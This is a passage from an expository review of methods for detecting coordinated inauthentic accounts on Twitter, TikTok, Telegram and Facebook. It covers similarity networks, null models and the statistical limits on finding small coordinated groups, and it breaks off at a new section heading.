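Twitter included an account in the archive if it believed the account had taken part in a state-linked operation. Its judgment is useful evidence because it had login data. But the company did not explain exactly how it identified the accounts, so outsiders can't tell how many it included by mistake. The archive also leaves out networks with no link to a state and any operation that Twitter missed. If Twitter caught some accounts because they shared the same links, a method that looks for shared links will do well on the archive and may do worse on undiscovered networks.

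The labels apply to accounts, not individual posts. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) points out that a hijacked account's record includes whatever its owner posted before the hijacking. One campaign's records go back 12 years. A researcher who treats every archived tweet as propaganda will therefore include some ordinary posts.

To test a detector, researchers also need accounts that were not part of the operation. For 26 campaigns, Seckin and colleagues collected more than 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days. Some of those accounts may be fake too. If a campaign used #crypto, for example, the comparison group might include a spammer's network, and correctly flagging it would count as a false positive.

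The two groups also have records of different lengths. The researchers collected at most 100 posts from an ordinary account on a given day, while many of Twitter's records span years. A program could score well by telling short records from long ones. Seckin and colleagues suggest choosing accounts that were active over similar periods, which would reduce the problem but leave fewer accounts to study.

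### From shared links to groups of accounts

Many researchers have built on the method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, which needs no labelled examples. It rests on the assumption that people who act independently will rarely behave in very similar ways. Like Facebook's SynchroTrap, it compares accounts' actions, but it uses only public data. The main steps are:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behaviour that coordinated accounts might share. It could be links, hashtags in a particular order, images, reposts or the timing of posts. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
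2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, and record how often each account shared each item.
3. Give less weight to items that many accounts shared.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest connections, often the top 1% or 0.5%.
6. Treat accounts that are still connected, directly or through others, as a group, and inspect the group by hand.

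Suppose four accounts share five web links the following numbers of times:

| Account | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Accounts that shared it | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A link's weight in this example is the base-2 logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link. All four accounts shared link 1, perhaps the day's main news story, so its weight is log₂(4/4), or 0. Two accounts shared link 2, so its weight is log₂(4/2), or 1. Multiplying each count by its link's weight gives A the row 0, 3, 2, 0, 0 and B the row 0, 2, 3, 1, 0.

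The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which compares the proportions in two rows:

similarity = sum of the products of matching entries / (length of first row × length of second row)

The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity between A and B is (3 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (√13 × √14), or 0.89. A score of 1 means both accounts shared the links in exactly the same proportions, and 0 means they had no weighted links in common.

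| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| C and D | 0.79 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.22 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.21 | 0 |

Without weights, C and D look nearly as coordinated as A and B, though the only thing C and D have in common is a story that everybody shared. The weights remove that false match. If the researcher then keeps only the strongest of the six connections, A and B form a group and C and D drop out. A cut-off of 0.2 would also keep the connection between B and C. A, B and C would then form one group, even though A and C have only the popular story in common.

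### Swapped usernames, protest pictures and a gun-control app

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* includes five case studies, each using a different trace of coordination. One uses handles, the @-names that Twitter users can change. In that study, 7,879 accounts had used the same handle as at least one other account. Six of them had passed seven handles among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. Some of the six repeatedly switched sides, and the group appeared to be raising money from both. Real campaigners have little reason to do this, so in this case the handle sharing is itself good evidence of deception.

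The evidence was weaker in a study of images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Twitter gave every uploaded picture a new web address, so the researchers compared the mix of colours in each picture instead, which also matched copies that were cropped or brightened slightly. They kept the top 1% of connections and identified 315 accounts in three groups, one that supported the protests and two that opposed them. The accounts in a group may have shared the same pictures unusually often because one operator ran them, or because committed supporters copied pictures from one another.

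For the third case, the researchers looked for accounts that had posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day around the 2018 American midterm elections. They reasoned that an operator might reword a message for each account but would probably keep the hashtags. They found 1,809 such accounts. The largest group on one day in October had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever someone in the United States died from gun violence, the app tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf to call for stricter gun laws.

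The method correctly identified these accounts as coordinated, since one app was writing their tweets. But a person who lends an account to a campaign isn't necessarily hiding anything, and the matching hashtags were not evidence that the users were invented. The researchers reported precision for some of their case studies, but this measured the share of flagged accounts that were coordinated, and the share that were fake could have been much lower.

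### Speed, repetition and degrees of coordination

On Facebook, Fabio Giglietto and his colleagues used a simpler test, which they turned into a program called CooRnet. As Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, the test first finds accounts, Pages or groups that shared the same link at almost the same time, then connects only those that did so repeatedly.

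Two Pages might post the same article within 20 seconds of each other by chance, especially if it has just been published, but they are unlikely to do so by chance with 15 different articles in a month. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes this reasoning from Giglietto's team. The test doesn't show whether the Pages are hiding a common owner, so the team checked the websites and stories by hand.

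CooRnet needs limits for "almost simultaneously" and "repeatedly", and the method in the worked example needs a similarity cut-off. Nizzoli and colleagues argued that a single cut-off discards too much information. They collected 11.3 million tweets from the month before the British general election of December 2019 and compared the 10,782 users who had retweeted most. With a similarity cut-off of 0.9, only six connections remained in the whole network.

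They instead used a statistical filter that could keep weak connections as well as strong ones. They then searched for communities, removed the weakest connections and searched again, repeating this until no connections were left. This gave them a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.9, for example, only the strongest 10% of connections remain. A community that is still largely intact at that point is highly coordinated, while one that has already shrunk is only loosely coordinated.

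The Conservative and Labour communities each had a small, tightly coordinated core and many loosely connected supporters. The most coordinated communities were small groups of campaigners and political opponents. One campaigned against the "loan charge", a tax on people who had used a particular kind of tax avoidance scheme, and most of its members were still connected at about 0.9. Another represented women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose, and its characteristic value was about 0.8. A third attacked Labour over antisemitism and had a value of about 0.55.

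So the users who would look most suspicious on this scale included people campaigning openly about their taxes and pensions. In the pensions group, the most coordinated users were also less likely to have been suspended by Twitter, which Nizzoli and colleagues took as a possible sign of a genuine grassroots campaign. Botometer scores had almost no relationship with coordination, so they were little help in telling the communities apart. The scale is useful for deciding which groups to examine, but a high value is not a reason to remove anyone.

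### Combining several traces

Twitter's archive made it possible to test how much a single trace can miss. Luceri and colleagues built five networks from 49 million tweets, using archived accounts from operations in six countries or pairs of countries and ordinary users who had discussed similar subjects. They connected accounts that reposted the same tweets, reposted the same users within seconds, shared the same links, used the same sequence of hashtags or wrote similar text. They also made a combined network, which connected two accounts if any of the five did. The table gives the share of each operation's accounts that the networks captured:

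| Origin | Fast reposts | Same reposts | Same links | Same hashtag sequence | Similar text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12% | 58% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 71% | 94% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 11% | 76% | 89% | 70% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 22% | 62% | 61% | 25% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 34% | 59% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 61% | 85% | 91% | 38% | 77% | 96% |

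An investigator who relied on shared links would have captured most of the Russian accounts but fewer than half of the Cuban ones. The percentages are not detection rates, because the networks also contained ordinary users, whom the researchers still had to separate from the fake accounts.

The usual way to do that is to remove weak connections. This barely worked with the strict cut-offs from earlier studies. Average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 depending on the trace, and guessing scores 0.5. Even the best cut-offs raised the range only to 0.52–0.72.

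Luceri and colleagues did better by removing accounts instead of connections. They scored each account by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account that resembles many others, particularly if those others also resemble many accounts. Two friends who constantly repost the same things have a strong connection but low centrality. Members of a large operation can have higher centrality even if they are only moderately similar, because each resembles many of the others. This approach raised precision by an average of 0.42 with about the same recall. In the combined network it scored 0.83 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5.

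The researchers used Twitter's labels to choose the best settings for both approaches in that comparison, which nobody can do for an unknown campaign. They also trained a program on the labels to recognise operation accounts from their positions in the combined network. On data from all the countries combined, the program had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70. About 6% of the accounts in the data belonged to operations, so its precision would be lower on a platform where such accounts are rarer.

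Merging the traces has a drawback. Two accounts that share a rare link seconds apart may end up with the same kind of connection as two that happened to use the same hashtags. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, keep reposts, hashtags, mentions and links in separate layers of a "multiplex" network. They also replace fixed time limits with a weight that fades gradually. Each time two accounts perform the same action, the connection between them in that layer grows by

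e^(−βΔt) / (*n* − 1)

where Δt is the time between the two actions, *n* is the number of accounts that used the same item, and β determines how quickly the evidence fades. Suppose β is set so that the evidence halves every ten minutes. If two accounts share a link ten minutes apart and only one other account ever shares it, their connection grows by 0.5/2, or 0.25. If the gap is an hour, it grows by only 0.008. If the gap is ten minutes but 1,001 accounts share the link, it grows by 0.0005.

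Each layer has its own β, because a repost usually follows the original faster than a reply does. The program chooses the β that divides each layer most clearly into communities, so it needs no labels. It then looks for groups that are closely connected across the four layers.

Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods and variants on the 26 campaigns that Seckin's team had prepared. Their own method had the best average rank, 3.12, on a measure they had devised to reward large and accurate groups. A method that used only synchronised mentions of other users averaged 3.38 on that measure, but had a better average rank than theirs across all six measures. The advantage of combining layers is therefore mainly reliability, since an investigator need not know in advance which trace an operator will leave.

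### Finding coordination in TikTok videos

TikTok offers fewer of these traces. Its users seldom repost videos or share links, and they often communicate through pictures and speech. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, adapted the method to 1.35 million videos about the American presidential election, posted by 362,000 users from August to October 2024. They transcribed speech with one program and used another to find videos that looked alike. For both speech and visuals, they connected two accounts only if the accounts had posted matching material in the same second at least twice.

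| Signal | Suspicious accounts found | What they posted |
|---|---|---|
| Same hashtags in the same order | 68 in August, a different 68 in September, 19 in October | Political clips and messages about candidates |
| Links to the same website | 16 in August, 33 in September | Promotion of a film about a candidate |
| Posting at the same times | Four groups in August, two main groups in September | Support for candidates, imitation news, merchandise, stock tips and appeals for money |
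| Same speech | 102 in August, 42 in September | Support for two different candidates |
| Near-identical video | 67 in August | Support for a candidate |
| Duets, stitches and video replies | None | Ordinary reactions and arguments |
| Wording of comments, and links in them | None | Remarks on popular videos |

Matching accounts by hashtags, links and timing thus worked on TikTok as it had on Twitter, and matching speech and video revealed further accounts. Traces specific to TikTok, such as duets and stitches, were much less useful. A duet shows a user's video beside someone else's, and a stitch plays part of someone else's video before the user's own. People often use both to react to celebrities or politicians, so two strangers may well respond to the same video. Similar comments were also poor evidence, because people watching the same popular video tend to make the same remarks.

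The researchers then looked for other signs that the accounts were fake. The 68 accounts from August all had usernames beginning with one candidate's name, and their videos had the same watermark. More than a third of the videos used computer-generated voices. Many of the September accounts posted debate clips beside unrelated footage, such as someone making chocolate. These videos looked like duets, but someone had edited the two halves together, possibly to make the copied clips harder to recognise.

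The 42 accounts that posted matching speech in September showed a candidate's photograph for a few seconds, then scenery, while a voice like the candidate's gave motivational advice. The team compared 426 of these recordings with 3,268 genuine ones and concluded that a substantial portion were synthetic. This is evidence of deception regardless of who ran the accounts, because listeners would have thought the candidate was speaking.

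Other cases are less clear. The watermark on the August videos read "Team" followed by the candidate's name, so the accounts were open about whom they supported, though not about who ran them. Another group sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise and was probably trying to make money. TikTok had no equivalent of Twitter's archive to check the results against, and two people judged the groups by hand. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues set strict limits to avoid accusing real users, so they probably missed some networks. The speech and video searches, for example, ignored matching material if accounts posted it even a few seconds apart.

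Different signals also tended to reveal different accounts, even among accounts that supported the same candidate and had similar names. As on Twitter, a search based on one signal would have missed much of the activity.

### Following links across X, Telegram and Facebook

A web link looks the same on every platform, so it is a convenient trace for comparing them. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024) gathered posts about the American election from May and June 2024. The posts came from about 178,000 accounts on X, 15,500 on Telegram and 6,100 on Facebook, counting channels, Pages and groups as accounts. They compared only accounts that had shared at least ten different links, and removed weak connections and accounts with low centrality.

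Most connections between platforms joined X accounts to Telegram channels, while the Facebook accounts remained largely separate. Accounts in the combined network shared links to The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American website, most often, at 23,513 times. They also shared seven websites affiliated with the Russian state. On Telegram alone, 33 closely connected channels shared RT and its video service Ruptly more than any other sources.

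Cinus and colleagues treated this as a possible sign of Russian interference. The links are a reasonable lead for investigators, but they can't show who ran the channels. Many of the channels promoted conspiracy theories about vaccines and 5G, and their owners might have shared RT's stories because they agreed with them. To attribute the channels to Russia, an investigator would need evidence such as payments, instructions or login data.

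The researchers also looked for accounts on each platform that posted very similar text. They found 57 on Telegram, 221 on X and 16 on Facebook. They had found almost none of these accounts through links.

### Coordinated groups with nothing to hide

All 16 of the Facebook accounts with similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media company. The researchers inspected the posts and found almost nothing misleading or inflammatory. A company that publishes the same material on several of its own Pages is coordinating them, but it isn't pretending that they belong to unrelated people. The researchers were studying "coordinated inauthentic activity" and still included the 16 in their total of 25 coordinated Facebook accounts, so most of the accounts in that total weren't fake.

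Nizzoli and colleagues cite tests by Vargas, Emami and Traynor in which earlier measures of coordination could not reliably tell covert campaigns from activists and fan communities in realistic conditions. Stricter limits on similarity and timing reduce chance matches but don't solve this general weakness of the method, because well-organised real people can meet them too.

Researchers therefore need evidence that is hard to explain unless someone is hiding their identity. That evidence was public for the six accounts that swapped pro-Trump and anti-Trump handles. In other cases only the platform can provide it, for example by showing that dozens of supposed strangers log in from one phone.

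## When coordination can be told from chance

A researcher has to establish that a coordinated group is real before asking whether it is hiding something. Software that divides a network into groups usually finds some even if every account acted independently. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, a 2004 paper by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, shows this with random graphs, in which connections are made at random. Some parts of a random graph are more densely connected than others by chance, and there are so many ways to divide the graph that at least one will make those parts look like communities.

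The three researchers measured this with modularity, a common score for how cleanly a network splits into groups. Some coordination detectors, including the multiplex method of Iannucci and colleagues, choose their settings by maximising the same score. Programs differ in how often they report groups that don't exist. In tests on random networks of 1,000 nodes, *Community detection algorithms* (2009) found that one program always correctly put every node in a single group, while another reported small, meaningless groups.

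To judge whether a group of accounts is surprising, researchers need a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they acted independently. Two studies of the same question, one with a null model and one without, came to opposite conclusions.

### Did governments' fake accounts work together?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, studied 84,262 accounts from Twitter's archive of state-linked operations. They counted reposts, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts linked to different states, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states. Their case studies paired Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran.

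The study assumed that every interaction between two states' accounts was coordinated. Such interactions were rare, with Cuban accounts directing 6,649 at other states' accounts, equal to about 0.14% of their 4.8 million tweets. Operators arguing about the same international disputes will sometimes reply to another state's accounts without knowing who runs them.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the analysis with a comparison group, the ordinary accounts that Seckin and colleagues had collected for 26 campaigns. They gave each account a suspiciousness score for its dealings with another state's campaign:

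score = (interactions with the campaign / all the account's interactions) × (interactions with the campaign / the campaign's original posts)

Suppose an account has made 50 reposts, ten of them from a campaign that has published 200 posts. Its score is 10/50 × 10/200, or 0.01. If an account with 5,000 reposts has reposted ten from a campaign with 20,000 posts, its score is only 0.000001, because a few matches are likely by chance when the account and the campaign both post so much.

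The team then tested whether the campaign accounts' scores tended to be higher than those of ordinary accounts discussing the same subjects. It did the same for five kinds of similarity, such as sharing the same links. None of the 197 tests gave a statistically significant result, and only nine pointed towards coordination. The Egyptian and Emirati accounts had seemed related to the Qatari ones in the raw counts, but the tests gave p-values of 0.49 for their reposts and 0.44 for their replies. These values mean that chance alone would, almost half the time, produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

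This undermines the published evidence that governments cooperated, but it doesn't rule out cooperation. Pantè's team had no comparison accounts for six of Wang's thirteen states, including Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Serbia. Some of the campaigns it did test were tiny, with 29 accounts for Qatar and 11 for Bangladesh. The test also compares whole groups of accounts, so it could miss a few cooperating accounts inside a large campaign. Pantè's team acknowledges that choosing ordinary accounts for comparison by hashtag can capture conversations that are too broad or too narrow.

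### How close in time is close enough

Some researchers count two actions as a match only if they occur within a set time of each other. Their limits have ranged from one second to a week, and they often don't explain the choice. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) warned that software can group accounts that were active at clearly different times.

Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, measured how much the choice of time window matters. For 14 known operations, they connected accounts that had reposted the same post within the same window, and tested seven window lengths from ten seconds to a day. Longer windows produced many more groups. For one Chinese operation, the average number of groups rose from 2.9 with ten-second windows to 576 with one-day windows, while the groups stayed about the same size.

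Short windows usually gave the highest precision, but only for operations that worked fast. For the Egyptian-Emirati campaign and one run from Ghana and Nigeria, over 80% of even the short windows contained groups made up mostly of operation accounts. For an Armenian campaign and one from Venezuela, almost none did. Longer windows caught slower operations but mixed their accounts with ordinary users who had reposted the same things.

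The researchers also tried overlapping windows, which should catch two reposts that are a few seconds apart but fall on either side of a boundary. The overlap made almost no difference, perhaps because their method already joined each window to the next, which may have solved most of the problem. An investigator can therefore save computing time by skipping the overlap, but still has to guess the window length, because the right length depends on the habits of an operation that nobody has found yet.

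### Testing one pair of accounts

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, measure how surprising the timing of each pair of accounts' actions is, rather than using a fixed time window. Their test uses only items that both accounts acted on, such as a link both shared. It measures the time from each action by one account to the other account's next action on the same item. It does this in both directions and averages the results.

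A computer then uses a null model to make 100 randomised versions of the accounts' actions on that item. If *r* of these versions have an average gap no longer than the real one, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/101. For example, if *r* = 2, the p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03.

To combine the p-values for all the items a pair shared, the researchers use Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms and compares the total with what chance would produce. If two accounts share three links and each has a p-value of 0.10, no single link is remarkable, but the combined p-value is about 0.03. Finally, they turn the combined value into a score:

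score = −ln(*p*) − 1

Pairs that act independently have an average score of 0. The pair with the three links scores about 2.4.

The result depends on what the null model counts as ordinary behaviour. The researchers compared four, all of which leave each account's choice of items unchanged and randomise only the times:

| Null model | How it chooses new times for an account's actions | What can still be mistaken for coordination |
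|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Evenly across the whole period in which anyone performed that kind of action | Being active in the same months, keeping the same hours, reacting to the same news |
| Uniform-account | Evenly across the account's own active period | Keeping the same hours, reacting to the same news |
| Account-activity | On the original date, at an hour when the account is usually active on that weekday | Reacting to the same news |
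| Item-virality | From the times at which all accounts acted on the same item | Keeping the same hours |

Two nurses on night shifts might both repost an article at four in the morning. This looks suspicious under the uniform-account model, but the account-activity model allows for their usual hours. If thousands of people repost a video of a goal within five minutes, only the item-virality model allows for the surge in reposts.

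A model that accounts for more innocent behaviour can also miss real coordination. If an operation's accounts do most of the sharing of a link, they create the very burst that the item-virality model treats as normal for that link. The model also has a problem with the study's data, which include only a sample of ordinary users. Many posts and links in the data were shared by exactly two accounts, and if each account acted once, the model always gives a p-value of 1, however close together in time they acted.

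### Finding a group among thousands

Among 10,000 accounts there are 49,995,000 pairs. A coordinating group of 100 accounts contains 4,950 of those pairs, or about one in 10,000. If each pair's score is entered in a table with a row and a column for every account, the group is a hidden block where scores are higher on average. Statisticians call finding such a block the planted submatrix problem, and they had worked out much of the theory before anyone applied it to fake accounts.

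Whether someone can detect the block depends on the number of accounts *n*, the size of the group *k* and the signal strength μ, which is the average score of the pairs inside the group. Under the distribution that Iannucci and colleagues assume, a weak signal of 0.31 means that about 10% of the group's pairs would have p-values below 0.05, compared with 5% of independent pairs. At a signal of 1.43, about 29% would.

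The simplest test adds up all the scores in the table. By chance, the total for 10,000 accounts typically differs from 0 by about the square root of 49,995,000, or 7,071. A group of 100 adds 4,950 × μ to the total, so the signal has to be about 7,071/4,950, or 1.43, before it matches the random variation. In general, the threshold is

√(2*n*(*n* − 1)) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

A group of ten has only 45 pairs, so its threshold is 157. The researchers capped every score at 20 in their analysis, so this test could never find a group of ten among 10,000 accounts.

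The spectral test makes better use of the pattern of scores by calculating the table's largest eigenvalue, which rises when the same accounts repeatedly have high scores with one another. (The eigenvector centrality that Luceri's team used comes from the same calculation.) Random scores alone give a largest eigenvalue of about 2√*n*, or 200 for 10,000 accounts. A group raises it noticeably only if μ is above a threshold of √*n*/(*k* − 1).

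An exhaustive search does better still. It tries every possible set of *k* accounts and looks for the one with the highest total score. There is also a lower limit that applies to every test, whatever its method. For small groups it is approximately

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

Below this limit, a test's false-alarm rate and its rate of missed groups add up to at least 0.34. Random guessing gives a total of 1, so a test below the limit might still provide some information, but it would not be reliable.

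| Signal needed among 10,000 accounts | Group of 100 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any reliable test | 0.31 | 1.24 |
| Exhaustive search | 0.43 | 1.75 |
| Spectral test | 1.01 | 11.1 |
| Sum test | 1.43 | 157 |

The formulas are approximations for very large numbers of accounts. The paper's exact equation for the lower limit gives about 0.32 for the group of 100, but only about 0.91 for the group of ten. Nobody has proved whether any test works between the lower limit and the exhaustive search's threshold.

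### Possible in principle but too slow

A group of 100 with a signal of 0.7 is above the threshold for an exhaustive search but below the thresholds for the two fast tests. The exhaustive search would find it in principle, but the number of possible sets of 100 accounts has 242 digits, so no computer could finish. The researchers call detection "impossible" below the lower limit, "hard" between that limit and the thresholds for the fast tests, and "easy" above those thresholds.

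The planted clique conjecture is the main reason to doubt that a cleverer program could make some hard cases easy. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each pair of *n* people to decide whether to connect them, then secretly picks *k* people and connects all of them to one another. With unlimited time, a program can find this hidden group, called a clique, if it has more than about 2 log₂ *n* members, or 27 people among 10,000. Under the conjecture, no fast algorithm can find cliques much smaller than √*n*, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

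Nobody has proved the conjecture, but decades of attempts to refute it have failed. In *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, Kunisky and Mao (2026) found better methods for cliques whose size is a fixed fraction of √*n*, but they report that no fast method is known for cliques that shrink relative to √*n* as the network grows. Cryptographers still rely on the problem being hard. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) based a new encryption scheme on it in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*.

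For coordinating groups with at least √*n* members, a fast test that works far below the sum test's threshold would also disprove the conjecture. For smaller groups, the argument covers only very weak signals. For stronger signals, "hard" means only that the sum and spectral tests both fail, and another fast method might succeed. Small groups are therefore the least settled case, and they include many of the carefully run networks that investigators most want to find.

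### Why several traces are better than one

Suppose that a group has the same signal μ in each of *M* kinds of action, such as reposting and using hashtags, and that the chance variation in each is independent. Adding a pair's scores across all of them multiplies the signal by *M* but the chance variation by only √*M*, because highs and lows partly cancel. The signal therefore becomes √*M* times as strong relative to the chance variation, and every threshold for μ falls by a factor of √*M*.

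With four traces, the spectral test's threshold for the group of 100 falls from 1.01 to about 0.51. A signal of 0.6 in each trace would then be detectable in the combined scores but not in any single trace. This gives a theoretical reason for the earlier finding that searches using several traces were more reliable.

In real operations the gain was much smaller. The researchers looked at seven kinds of action, but on average a pair of accounts had acted on the same item in only 1.34 of them. Different members of an operation also left different traces, so adding the scores diluted the strongest signal with weaker ones. Pooling all seven kinds put more operations in the easy zone than a typical single kind did, but every operation it put there was already easy to detect from at least one kind alone.

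### Results for 26 known operations

Iannucci and colleagues applied the theory to the 26 campaigns that Seckin's team had prepared. They used seven kinds of action, which were hashtags, links, mentions, and replies and reposts, each of the last two counted both by post and by the post's author. They obtained 199 networks, including pooled versions.

The average signal of the operations' accounts ranged from 3.43 under the uniform-modality model to 0.37 under the item-virality model. The spectral test needs a signal of 1.01 to find 100 accounts among 10,000, so whether a typical operation of that size seems detectable could depend on the null model alone.

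The researchers used the known accounts to measure each signal, then checked whether the spectral method could recover those accounts. They told it how many to look for. The table shows its median F1, the measure that combines precision and recall:

| Null model | Share of networks in the easy zone | F1 in the easy zone | F1 in the hard zone | F1 in the impossible zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
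| Uniform-account | 81% | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Account-activity | 54% | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Item-virality | 36% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Half of the networks had no measurable signal under the item-virality model. Overall, the zones predicted the method's success well, since it recovered almost nothing outside the easy zone. But an investigator can't determine an unknown campaign's zone, because measuring its signal requires knowing which accounts belong to it. The thresholds are more useful for planning, since they can show that a search among 10,000 accounts is unlikely to find a group of ten unless its members coordinate very closely.

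The spectral method did best on reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model, with a median F1 of 0.62 against all the known accounts in an operation. The best of the 20 methods and variants in the researchers' earlier comparison had scored 0.39. Using only the best combination makes the improvement look larger than it would be in practice, because nobody knows in advance which kind of action an operation will use. Over all seven kinds, the same null model gave a median of 0.40. The two comparisons also used the labels differently. The new method was given the group's size, while the old ones were scored on whichever of their groups best matched the labels.

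### A dense group may be the wrong group

One way to check a suspicious group is to test whether its members are more closely connected than expected by chance. Researchers did this by shuffling the scores among the pairs of accounts 100 times and repeating the search for dense groups each time. In nearly every network, the real data contained a group significantly denser than those in the shuffled data.

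That group was often not the operation. Under the account-activity model, 51 networks fell in the impossible zone. A search that didn't know the operation's size found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but only 15 of those groups included more of the operation's accounts than a random selection probably would. When the researchers pooled all seven kinds of action, the spectral method returned groups with scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the operations' own, depending on the null model. But the returned groups' median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, so most of their members were from the comparison group of supposedly ordinary users.

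Panayiotou and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a different method. With one-minute windows, the largest group in the Egyptian-Emirati data consisted almost entirely of operation accounts for most of the campaign. But its members rarely reposted more than one item together in the same minute, so ranking groups by the strength of their connections would have put this one too low.

The theory also departs from real data in two ways. It assumes that the scores of different pairs of accounts are independent, which is false for pairs with an account in common. If one person reacts to every news story within seconds, that person will have high scores with many other fast readers, who will also have high scores with one another. The theory also assumes a single group whose members all coordinate to the same degree, while everyone else acts independently. Fan clubs, protest movements and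 operations that divide their accounts into teams break that assumption.

Under these assumptions, the dense groups of mostly ordinary accounts should not exist. "Easy" therefore means that a fast test would detect the group in an idealised population, but on a real platform the same test may find a fan club first. "Impossible" is also approximate. There were 15 successes in those 51 networks, when luck alone should have produced two or three. One reason is that many pairs had no items in common and counted as 0, which reduces the random variation and can make a group easier to find than the formulas predict.

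It is also odd that the two crudest null models recovered the operations best, even though they misjudged ordinary users most. This is probably because the operation accounts' records often cover much longer periods than ordinary users' do. Suppose two accounts each repost an article once, at random times. The chance that the reposts fall within an hour of each other is about one in 22,000 if the records cover five years, and about one in 36 if they cover three days. The same small gap could therefore count as stronger evidence against an operation account. Another possibility is that Twitter mostly caught operations that made no effort to disguise their timing.

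### Unusual overlap instead of unusual timing

The four null models take the items two accounts shared as given and test only whether the timing was unusual. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, leaves out timing and tests whether two accounts shared more of the same posts, hashtags or links than their activity and the items' popularity would explain.

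Their null model starts with a list of every time an account used an item. Shuffling the items among the accounts keeps each account as active and each item as popular as before, but breaks the connection between accounts and items. The researchers use a faster approximation of this shuffle to generate 100,000 chance similarities for each combination of activity levels, then count how many are at least as high as the real one.

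The method corrects an error in any approach that uses a fixed similarity cut-off, which ignores the fact that more active accounts tend to look more similar by chance. Two accounts that each use hashtags ten times typically have a similarity of about 0.2 by chance, while two that each use them 500 times have one above 0.9. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce such a score less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. A cut-off of 0.7 would flag both pairs.

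To rank accounts, the best version multiplies each pair's p-values for posts, hashtags and links, then multiplies the results for all of an account's partners. The final number can rank accounts but is not a p-value, because the pieces of evidence overlap. On the scale where guessing scores 0.5, this version averaged about 0.75 over nine campaigns. It scored 1.00 on one Venezuelan campaign and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but 0.34 on one from Iran, where it tended to rank ordinary users as more suspicious than the operation's accounts.

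Even the average applies only to very active accounts, because the researchers left out any account without at least ten suitable posts and ten sufficiently common items of one kind. This removed about half of the 9,800 operation accounts and 96% of the 142,000 ordinary ones, so about half of the accounts left to rank were fake. Silva and colleagues also point out that their model doesn't account for topics or communities. Two birdwatchers may have far more links in common than activity and popularity predict, because both like birds.

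Neither October paper controls for everything. An investigator could combine their methods to look for accounts that share unusual items at unusual times, but nobody has yet tested that combination on the labelled campaigns.

When accounts are very active, researchers also need to check the size of an effect, because with enough data even a trivial preference becomes statistically significant. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language coordinated accounts in Japanese-language discussion on X, looked for outside accounts that were amplifying them. On average, 1.83% of outsiders' reposts were of posts by the coordinated accounts, so an outside account with 10,000 reposts would be expected to repost them about 183 times by chance. If it had reposted them 250 times, chance would be a very poor explanation, yet 97.5% of its reposts would still be of other accounts.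 The study therefore counted an account as an amplifier only if the result was significant and at least half of its reposts were of the coordinated accounts.

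## Whether the networks reached people or changed their views

Finding a network does not show that it had any effect. Four outcomes are easy to confuse: how much the accounts posted, how many real people saw the posts, what those people came to believe about other people's opinions, and whether they changed their own views or votes. In the invented street debate, the operators' 300 accounts might post 600 comments, which 500 residents see. Perhaps 200 of them conclude that most people want the street closed, and five change their minds. A news story about 600 fake comments would be accurate, but readers could not infer any of the other three numbers from it.

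### Many posts and few readers

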